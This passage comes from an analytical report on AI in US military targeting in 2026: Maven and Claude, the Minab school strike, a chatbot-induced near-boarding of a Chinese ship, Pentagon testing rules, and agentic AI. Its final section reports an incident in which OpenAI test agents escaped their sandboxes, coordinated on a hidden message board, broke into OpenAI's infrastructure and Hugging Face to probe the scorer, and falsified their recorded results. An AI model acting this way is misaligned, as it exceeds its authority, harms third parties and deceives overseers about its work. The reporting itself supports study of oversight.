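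Accounts of Claude's part also differ. War on the Rocks reports that Claude, working through Maven, generated and ranked the first day's targets. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A source told CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports. These accounts may be compatible, because a summary that draws an officer's attention to a building can be the first step towards bombing it. But if Claude mainly summarised documents, the first day's targets provide little evidence of how well a language model picks targets.

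The first day's strikes also drew on work from before the war. The United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades, and the Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, attributes hundreds of coordinates to the software in the first 24 hours, fewer than the 1,000 or more targets American forces hit. This fits Lindsay's view that such use of AI depends on decades of investment.

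### What the numbers count

War on the Rocks puts the tempo of the opening day at more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The published figures for the campaign measure several different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets hit | Military Times, citing the Washington Post |
| 5,500 by 11 March | Targets hit | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
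| 13,000 in 38 days | Strikes | War on the Rocks, citing Pentagon data |
| About 1,000 a day | Potential targets processed | Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, to CBS News |
| 5,000 in a day | Pace of targeting, not defined further | Project Maven, according to War on the Rocks |

None of these figures is a count of correct targets. A target can also be struck more than once. Israel had made more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March, so 13,000 American strikes may have hit far fewer than 13,000 places.

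Speed can still be valuable. A missile launcher that drives away within the hour is worth finding quickly, and two people familiar with Maven told the Post that the faster pace reduced Iran's ability to strike back. But a faster process can also produce more mistakes, even if the software is as accurate as before:

wrong targets struck = targets suggested × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that reviewers miss

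Suppose, with invented numbers, that software suggests 1,000 targets, 2% of them are wrong, and reviewers miss a quarter of the wrong ones. Five wrong targets get through. Now suppose the software suggests 4,000 targets with the same error rate. The same reviewers have a quarter of the time for each target and miss half of the wrong ones, so 40 get through, eight times as many as before.

According to War on the Rocks, intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour with Maven. At that rate, twenty reviewers would have 72 seconds for each decision. To spend ten minutes on each decision, the military would need about 167 reviewers working at once.

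To learn the error rate, Central Command would have to record where each suggestion came from, how old the evidence was, and whether reviewers accepted it. People who had not chosen the targets would then have to check a random sample of the places struck, using evidence the original staff had not used. Even if they found no mistakes in 300 sampled strikes, the rule of three shows that this result would be compatible with an error rate of 1%, or 130 wrong strikes out of 13,000.

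Officials have released no such data. The latest public test of Maven, the 2024 comparison with human analysts, did not cover Claude. Cooper's assurance that humans decide establishes who is responsible for a strike, but not how often the decision is right.

### The Chinese cargo ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that a chatbot's mistake had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Many outlets have since repeated CNN's story, but none of them has independently confirmed it.

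According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst asked a chatbot about information on the ship's manifest that came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which officers treated like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

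CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. That distinction may not matter much. A former senior official told CNN that the government's own tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports.

The standard report format failed as a safeguard. When people wrote these reports, a reader could take the format as a sign that a trained analyst had studied the sources and was prepared to defend the conclusion. A chatbot can produce the same format without that work. Dehghani's warning that language models hide who wrote something applies here, because the officers did not know that a machine had drawn the conclusion. The analyst should also have compared the answer with the underlying intelligence. TechRadar's *'It almost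 started a war'* notes that there is no information about which checks took place before the report reached the people preparing the operation.

The safeguard that worked was a second look at the evidence before forces did something they could not easily undo. The reviewers did not need to understand the chatbot, and the same check could have caught a careless human analyst's mistake. But it took time, and Montgomery told CBS News that the turnaround for the next strike in Iran could be under four hours. That leaves less time for anyone to raise doubts. Officers may also check a plan to board a Chinese ship more carefully than a routine strike, though the published accounts do not explain what prompted the review.

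One source's claim that the false report "almost started a war" is a judgement about how China would have reacted to a boarding that never took place. The case also can't show how often such errors occur, because the public heard about this one after somebody had caught it, and any uncaught errors would still look like ordinary intelligence. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that comparable mistakes had happened before and that no standard joint guidelines exist for catching AI errors in target selection.

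### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab while children and teachers were inside. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), drawing on the investigative outlet Drop Site News, reports at least 156 deaths, including 120 children and 26 teachers. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report, counts at least 123 children among more than 150 dead. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths. President Trump at one point blamed Iran without evidence, but a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the United States was responsible.

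Many people immediately suspected AI because the dispute over Claude was still in the news. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a common human mistake was more likely. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officers and others who blamed the people who had gathered intelligence and compiled target lists over many years.

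The building had once been part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the base by 2015 and that a play area was visible by 2017. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

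Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone ordered vetting for the school.

In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators had found over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays the details. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The order for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to check targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Palantir has said it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

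The September report changes the lesson that many drew in March. People did make the original error, as the earlier accounts held, but some staff also apparently assumed that because Maven could combine many kinds of data and rank targets in seconds, it would notice when a record was seven years out of date. Maven was not checking for that, and no public evidence shows that anyone had tested whether it could. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school, and nothing published connects Claude to it.

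Albergotti went further and wrote that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible for software instructed to search the internet or to compare old and new satellite images, but the system in use was a different one. A language model that summarises documents could have found the 2019 note only if it had access to the tool that held it.

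The strike also shows why hitting targets accurately does not mean the targets were correct. One person told the Post that the building itself was an approved target, listed as a factory. If so, the missiles hit the building planners had chosen, and an evaluation that compared the damage with the coordinates would have counted the strike as a success.

Neither the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry into the school strike nor the evidence behind them is public. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). In October, officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been all but complete for months, and people familiar with the matter said the Pentagon meant to hold the report at least until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. A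 UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd.

### Faster systems and more of them

American officials have mostly responded to the war by seeking more AI more quickly. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply frontier models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to War on the Rocks. A presidential memorandum of 5 June called for "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" AI, but did not name an office to check for those qualities or provide money for the work. After the Los Angeles Times investigation, the Pentagon announced an initiative for AI agents. Palantir has built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

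Palantir's new tools address one cause of the Minab strike. Some targeting experts also want software that automatically compares target lists with public maps, with people reviewing any mismatches. This would probably have flagged the school. It would still need testing on sites whose true use is known, including military ones. If it raised too many false alarms, busy staff would learn to dismiss them. If it rarely raised any, staff might take the absence of an alarm as proof that a target was sound, repeating the mistake they made with Maven.

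Five people told the Post that Israel's forces also use Maven, though it is unclear how much the two countries use it for joint operations. Many of the locations on the American list came from Israeli intelligence. When allies share target data, each may assume that the other has checked an entry, and a mistake in one database can then reach several armed forces.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who helped bring AI into targeting by running Project Maven in its first years, is one of the sharper critics. He told the Post that giving a model current and accurate data had been the biggest challenge since the project began. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. In his view, software that suggests more targets increases the need for skilled people to check them.

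War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon should adopt AI widely but lacks the capacity to evaluate what it buys. The Pentagon promised to demonstrate its main AI projects by July, but it missed that deadline and has not commented on their status. According to War on the Rocks, proper testing would speed up adoption, because operators bypass systems they do not trust. The Minab findings suggest the opposite danger, since the staff there reportedly trusted Maven too much.

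### Secrecy and costs borne by others

Armed forces may learn slowly from such mistakes because the restraints that slow the spread of AI among firms are weak in war, according to Scott Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point who writes in a personal capacity. His *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* responds to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal" technology and will spread gradually because firms are cautious and mistakes cost them money.

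Armed forces fear falling behind an enemy, so they have a strong incentive to adopt technology before they understand it. The Pentagon's AI strategy, published in January, directs staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It also threatens the funding of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. Both policies give officers a reason to keep using systems they doubt.

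Much of the harm from failures also falls on people other than the system's users. A company whose hiring software discriminates may lose a lawsuit, but the victims of a failed targeting system are often foreign civilians with little power over the force that uses it. Sullivan adds that civilian harm can grow even if every target is lawful. Israel's AI tools raised the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. The law prohibits any strike expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, but it sets no limit on the total harm across strikes. If each lawful strike is expected to kill two civilians, ten strikes would be expected to kill 20, and 1,000 would be expected to kill 2,000.

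Secrecy then hides the results, because outsiders cannot inspect a classified target list the way a judge may notice a legal citation invented by a chatbot. The military may not know the truth either. Sullivan cites research by military analysts which found that misidentification caused about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012, and that confirmation bias was a recurring problem. For example, staff who expect to see an enemy base may keep seeing one after the site has become a school.

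The handling of the Minab inquiry since Sullivan published his article in March fits his argument well. The Associated Press had to reconstruct the strike from outside, and five months afterwards the Pentagon had still not accepted responsibility, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The strikes that the public learns about are also a biased sample. Journalists could investigate a school with more than 100 dead, witnesses and satellite images, but they would be much less likely to learn of a missile destroying an empty warehouse by mistake.

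His argument is weaker for some other uses of AI. One of his examples is Test in Ukraine, a programme that lets foreign companies try their weapons in combat while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk. But Ukrainians also gain from a drone that works, and the pilots flying it quickly see when it doesn't, so the feedback is unusually good. Armed forces also suffer from some of their own errors, as in the Patriot shootings, after which the Army changed its procedures. Learning seems hardest when the victims are strangers and the failure is difficult to see, as is often the case when software helps to choose buildings as targets.

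Withholding details of Maven's errors from the public is justified, because an enemy who knew which vehicles or buildings it misreads could exploit the weakness. That does not justify withholding them from Congress or from independent evaluators with security clearances. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House armed services committee the Minab report within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days would not start until the Pentagon declared the report complete.

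## Testing rules written for fixed systems, 2012 to 2026

The software that ranked targets in Iran probably fell outside Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known rule on AI in war, because the directive covers weapons and the software only gave advice. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012, before large language models existed, and revised it in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. The directive deals carefully with later changes to a weapon, but it was written for machines with a known job, whose engineers could tell testers what had changed since the last test.

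### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has chosen. The group must be a particular one, such as a formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of tank. A missile sent after one column is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to attack any T-72 it finds in a valley is autonomous. Patriot in automatic mode is also autonomous, even though its crew can stop it.

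The directive bans neither kind and, as Lawfare explains, only sets out when a weapon needs extra review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon thought it prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups seemed to imagine that the Pentagon had a secret stockpile of them.

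Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior review, provided they target equipment, not people. Patriot's automatic mode fits this exemption, which makes sense in a heavy missile attack but would also have covered the Patriot units that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

Even exempt weapons need realistic testing and must work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive's definition of failure covers human error, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations as well as faulty code. The directive aims to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level rather than the lowest possible level, because a weapon could achieve the lowest risk by never firing.

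Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The directive's testing rules are stronger than one might expect from that criticism, at least for the machines they were meant for.

### When a weapon needs new tests

If a weapon is changed after its first operational tests, the directive requires further tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers must also look for new "operating states". On an air-defence battery, these might include standby and ready to fire, and engineers keep a table of how the system can move between them. For Patriot in 2003, such a table would have shown that "ready", combined with automatic mode and a track labelled as a missile, led straight to a launch.

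Under the directive, an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. These criteria would have triggered a review when Patriot moved from central Europe to the Gulf and when Maven moved from desert to jungle, if the directive had existed in 1991 and had covered Maven.

The phrase "test now, deploy forever", which War on the Rocks uses for the Pentagon's traditional approach, is therefore a little unfair to the directive. Its weakness is that somebody has to compare the new version with the approved one and judge whether the difference is substantial. For a weapon with ten operating states, the table has at most 100 entries, and an engineer can check them all. A language model has no comparable table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible instructions 20 tokens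 long is:

100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

Most possible inputs to a general-purpose model would be gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still too many to list. An image classifier also accepts more possible inputs than anyone could test, but its job is fixed, so testers can photograph a sample of the vehicles it is supposed to recognise. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks to sample.

A new release may also make small changes throughout a model's answers that its developer cannot describe in advance. Under the rule, senior officials would have to review the same product several times a year if every release counted as a substantially different algorithm, and would never have to review an update if none did.

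The Pentagon's ethical principles of 2020, which the directive repeats, contain the same assumption. In them, the Pentagon commits to giving AI "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing it within those uses. A general-purpose model could meet this requirement if the Pentagon approved it for a few named tasks and blocked the rest, but staff would then lose much of the flexibility they wanted it for.

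### Models that only advise

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines and any system that is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, who then oversaw the policy, told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

The exclusion of non-weapons matters more for language models. Under the directive, the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon include pointing out potential targets to an operator and ranking those already selected. Software that does this inside a missile launcher has to meet the directive's standards, but software that does it on a digital map at headquarters apparently does not, even though a mistake there can send many missiles to the wrong places.

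The rule could be extended only to software that nominates or ranks targets, which would avoid covering everything a commander consults, such as weather forecasts and spreadsheets. There is a reasonable argument for leaving out advice altogether, since a person still makes the decision and the Pentagon's separate manual on operational testing applies to AI-enabled systems more widely. But that argument assumes the person will catch the machine's errors, and some staff relied on Maven to catch their own, expecting it to flag old intelligence.

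The Pentagon has had an opportunity to make that change. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force. Even the basic definitions are in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them without replacing them.

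### The six tenets of 2021

Advisory software comes under a looser set of guidelines. In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, issued a memo setting out six tenets for "responsible AI". They cover governance, users' trust in the systems, a product's whole life from purchase to retirement, checking requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and a skilled workforce. The tenet on trust calls for testing that includes real-time monitoring, which suits a changing model better than a single test before approval.

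The memo didn't fully match the directive. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* criticised the memo for referring to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", a term the Pentagon had not defined anywhere. The memo also had less force than the directive. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told NPR, in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. She said that people building AI at the Pentagon understood that the tenets were important, but that the tenets were not rules.

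### A year to approve, three months to replace

Before software can run on a government network, officials have to certify that it is secure enough. War on the Rocks reports that a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. Suppose that it takes 12 months and that the developer replaces its model every three. Officials start work on version 1 on the day it comes out and, as soon as they approve it, start on whichever version is then the newest:

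| Month | Newest version | Approved version in use | Releases behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 21 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 24 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The approved version is four releases behind on its first day of service and seven behind just before it is replaced. If certification took 18 months, it would already be six releases behind on its first day.

Staff who have used an old version for a year know some of its faults, and they might do better with it than with a newer model that nobody has tested. But they would go without a year of improvements that an enemy with faster procedures might have.

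The Pentagon could instead always use the newest version and test it in service. If the tests still took 12 months, the results would describe a model the developer had replaced nine months earlier. A faster security check alone would not solve this, because a secure model can still give bad advice. Congress has written into law both continuous authorisation and arrangements for one service to accept another's approval, but War on the Rocks calls that mutual acceptance largely aspirational.

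### Fewer testers and a 30-day rule

Since 2025 the Pentagon has sped up its adoption of AI while reducing its capacity to test it. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing roughly in half and gave it seven days to do so. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. According to War on the Rocks, the office has also not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

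In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy directed the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release and left the method to later guidance. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements that are not written into law. Some of the barriers deserved to be removed, but the board cannot supply the information that a waived test would have produced.

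The June memorandum repeated the demand for new models within a month. It also ordered standard testing methods, a plan for computing power and a reserve corps of outside experts, all of which would help if Congress paid for them. According to *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell, agencies must test systems for security and reliability, and their contracts must stop suppliers from disabling, degrading or materially modifying them. That contract condition could help testers a great deal, because it would keep suppliers from quietly changing a model after testing.

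Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy, though it allows waivers of up to a year. War on the Rocks interprets this as a response to Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude. It expresses concern that the Pentagon will now favour suppliers that impose fewer limits, even though the department cannot check for itself how well any of their models work.

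The Pentagon relies on benchmarks that suppliers provide for evidence about quality, an arrangement that War on the Rocks calls "rent-a-bench". A supplier chooses the tests, knows what is in them, and has no reason to include old satellite images of an Iranian port, even if it reports the scores honestly. The department also often fails to secure the rights to data from its own operations, so it may be unable to build better tests from cases it has already seen.

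The Pentagon has written rules for software development that account for changing models. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires programmers to treat AI-generated code as unverified and a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Intelligence reports written with a chatbot's help could carry the same record. The officers preparing to board the Chinese cargo ship would then have known which model had helped to write the report they were reading.

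### Ten projects under review

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a review of how the Pentagon applies its responsible-AI guidelines. It surveyed officials on ten projects out of more than 300, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. According to KJZZ, six officials said their teams had identified risks with using the projects in an operational environment. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment.

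The six reports of risks are the least worrying of these findings, because a team that reports risks has looked for them. The other four projects may be safer or may have had less scrutiny. The three officials who did not know about monitoring are a bigger concern, because monitoring is needed to catch faults that appear after approval. However, some projects were at an early stage, and most officials reported at least initial steps towards following the tenets.

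ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that GAO selected its cases, so the results don't show that 40% of Pentagon AI projects ignore the tenets. Even if GAO had drawn ten projects at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a share of anywhere from about 12% to 74% of all projects.

In February 2026 the division responsible for the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while their office was being reorganised. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A working council meant to help parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from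 four of those parts said more cooperation could have eased problems they ran into during the gap.

The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days after the report came out.

### The case for speed

Hegseth has complained that Pentagon committees take months or years to act. His argument is strongest for weapons that protect people. In a memo on defences against drones, signed on 28 September 2026, he told officials to treat delay as an operational risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the memo's interim approvals, which let troops use equipment before the paperwork is finished if testing indicates a low or manageable risk.

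Delay does cost lives if the equipment works. Suppose that a new defence would save *d* lives a month and that further testing would take *t* months. Suppose also that the testing has a chance *p* of finding a fault that would otherwise kill *L* people. On lives alone, the testing is worthwhile if:

*p* × *L* > *d* × *t*

In a hypothetical case, a system would save two lives a month but needs six more months of testing, so waiting would lose 12 lives. If testing has a 20% chance of finding a fault that would kill 30 people, it saves six lives on average, and the army should field the system now. The army should wait if the chance is 50%, because testing then saves 15 lives on average.

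An official who wants to move quickly therefore needs some idea of *p*. Engineers can make a decent estimate for a jammer that resembles ten earlier jammers, but they have little evidence for a language model in a new role, and they will have less with half the testers gone. The sum also treats all deaths alike, though the 12 may be a force's own soldiers and the 30 may be foreign civilians.

Advocates of speed can also point out that use reveals faults that tests miss. A fault that appears once in 1,000 uses has only about a 26% chance of showing up in 300 trials, but in 10,000 uses it should appear about ten times. Israeli crews found Patriot's clock error in service, and Skydio learned about Russian jamming by going to Ukraine. In both cases, someone could see that the system had failed. But staff used the target database for years without discovering that its entry for the school in Minab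 was wrong.

The drone memo deals sensibly with repeated reviews. According to the announcement text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a system already reviewed for weapons safety doesn't need a second review for the same configuration and use unless a material change has introduced a new danger. The memo also tells officials to reuse relevant test data for comparable decisions, but it leaves them to judge whether a new location counts as a material change. A sensor that picks out drones over an empty desert may struggle near a city with birds and air traffic, so Directive 3000.09, which explicitly names the operating environment, is safer on this point.

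### What continuous testing would take

Testing throughout a model's life is the natural answer to the case for speed, because approval can then come early without being final. The Pentagon's purchasing rules only partly provide for this. In another review, GAO found that testing policies for urgent purchases and software included some elements of repeated testing and user feedback. Policies for the larger programmes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked them, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

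Testers would first need a fixed version of each model, along with a record of its instructions, tools and data sources, since a change in any of these can change the answers. They would then need their own test cases for each approved task, hidden from the supplier, to run on every release. Suppose the old version makes errors in 2% of cases and the testers want an 80% chance of noticing if the new one makes them in 4%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of cases for each version is:

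*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

Testing ten tasks on each of four releases a year would produce about 45,600 answers to grade. If each answer is a routine summary that takes an expert five minutes to check, two full-time graders could do the work. If each is a proposed target that takes an hour to check, the work needs about 24 people, more than twice the number of posts the responsible-AI division has on paper. The Pentagon could test every new release on routine summaries fairly cheaply, but it would have to pay for a much larger staff to test targeting.

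Test cases also become outdated as enemies adapt, and some models can recognise a test and may behave differently in it. Evaluators would therefore have to check random samples of real work too. A new release could first run beside the old one, with its answers going only to the evaluators, until they had seen enough to trust it with a particular task. Users would need fresh practice, because they may check a more fluent version less. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that troops need to know a system's operating limits and when not to hand a decision to it.

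Browne and Bailey add that an AI system that was ready at deployment can become "un-ready" later. They want contracts that let the military inspect and update what it has bought, and a fallback in case the system misbehaves. Their framework is explicitly for narrow systems, so it still starts from a known task. The Pentagon could apply it to a general-purpose model one task at a time, but each task would need its own approval.

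Someone also has to decide what counts as passing. Plummer (2025), in *Four AI Policy Choices Policymakers Can’t Afford to Get Wrong*, points out that engineers, troops and lawyers would define "trustworthy" differently. Engineers would stress security against tampering, troops would ask whether the system helps them in the field, and lawyers would look for human control. A model could meet one standard and fail another, so evaluators would have to set the thresholds before seeing the results.

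Testers would also need the authority to withdraw a model that a commander likes. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a Senate proposal would create a robotics command, much like the one planned under Project Agincourt, with power over its own operational testing. Testers inside the command would probably learn of faults sooner than a distant office would, but they would report them to the general who had asked for the weapon.

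## AI agents that exceed their instructions, 2025 to 2026

Most of the Pentagon's testing rules are written for software that responds to one input and then waits for the next. An agent takes many steps by itself, and armed forces are now acquiring agents for work as serious as targeting. In June, Tucker (2026) reported on one such tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* and noted continuing worries about how much power software agents have and who governs them.

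### From answers to actions

A person decides what to do with each result from a classifier or a chatbot. An agent instead works in a loop. The model receives its goal and a record of earlier actions and their results, then chooses the next action, such as searching a database or running a program. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on time or cost.

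Suppose an officer wants options for stopping a missile unit before it crosses a river. A chatbot could suggest some from the documents at hand. An agent could look up the unit in a target database, order a new satellite image, run a classifier on it, work out which aircraft are in range and put a finished strike plan in the commander's queue. This could save the staff hours of work, but the officer might read only the final plan and see none of the hundreds of unwatched steps that produced it.

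Small risks add up over that many steps. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of overstepping its authority at each step, and the steps were independent, the chance of at least one such action in 500 steps would be:

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

A tester who graded the steps one at a time would find that the agent behaved properly 99.9% of the time.

### Success by the wrong means

When Patriot's computer mistook a Tornado jet for a missile, it picked the wrong label from a fixed list. It could not write a new program or use another unit's password. An agent that can run programs has no fixed list of actions, so nobody can examine every possible action in advance. It can also fail by competently pursuing its task through means that nobody authorised.

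Narrow systems gave a partial warning of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from about a decade ago that learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting the same targets again and again instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. But the boat could only move around its course, and the program could not leave the game to tamper with the scoring. Developers had long known that a learning system might cheat, but they could not tell from that experience how far a more capable one would go.

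### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. Its test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access. According to OpenAI, agents got past these controls, contacted one another and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. Nobody had told them to do any of this. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

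OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which measures AI capabilities, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the test launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

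If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 3.5% of the agents joined the attack. The share was 58% among agents that used the board, and over 90% among the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack. None of these figures is a general rate of misbehaviour, because the agents copied one another's discoveries and took on one another's aims. The 700 cases are therefore closer to one large event than to 700 independent ones.

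Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Most had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would reject an answer obtained that way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

Difficult tasks played a large part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some were impossible because of mistakes in the test. A targeting agent would be in a similar position if a commander asked for a lawful option and none existed. It should say so. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping. An armed force could test for the same behaviour by including requests that have no acceptable answer.

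Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. A tester who saw only the agents that refused or intervened would have formed a very different opinion of the system.

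The investigation had limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential material, although the investigators say they note any omission important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Many of the transcripts, the records of what each agent wrote and did, were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them and found those agents often unreliable. Sol had also taken part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to Sol and most of the rest to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

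In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified the recorded result of something they had done. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning was nearly always about fooling the scorer, not people. Even so, this creates a new difficulty for anyone who judges a system by its record, and evaluators of agents need logs that the agents cannot access. Patriot's record from 1991 was incomplete, but its software did not alter the evidence.

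### Missing safeguards and missed warnings

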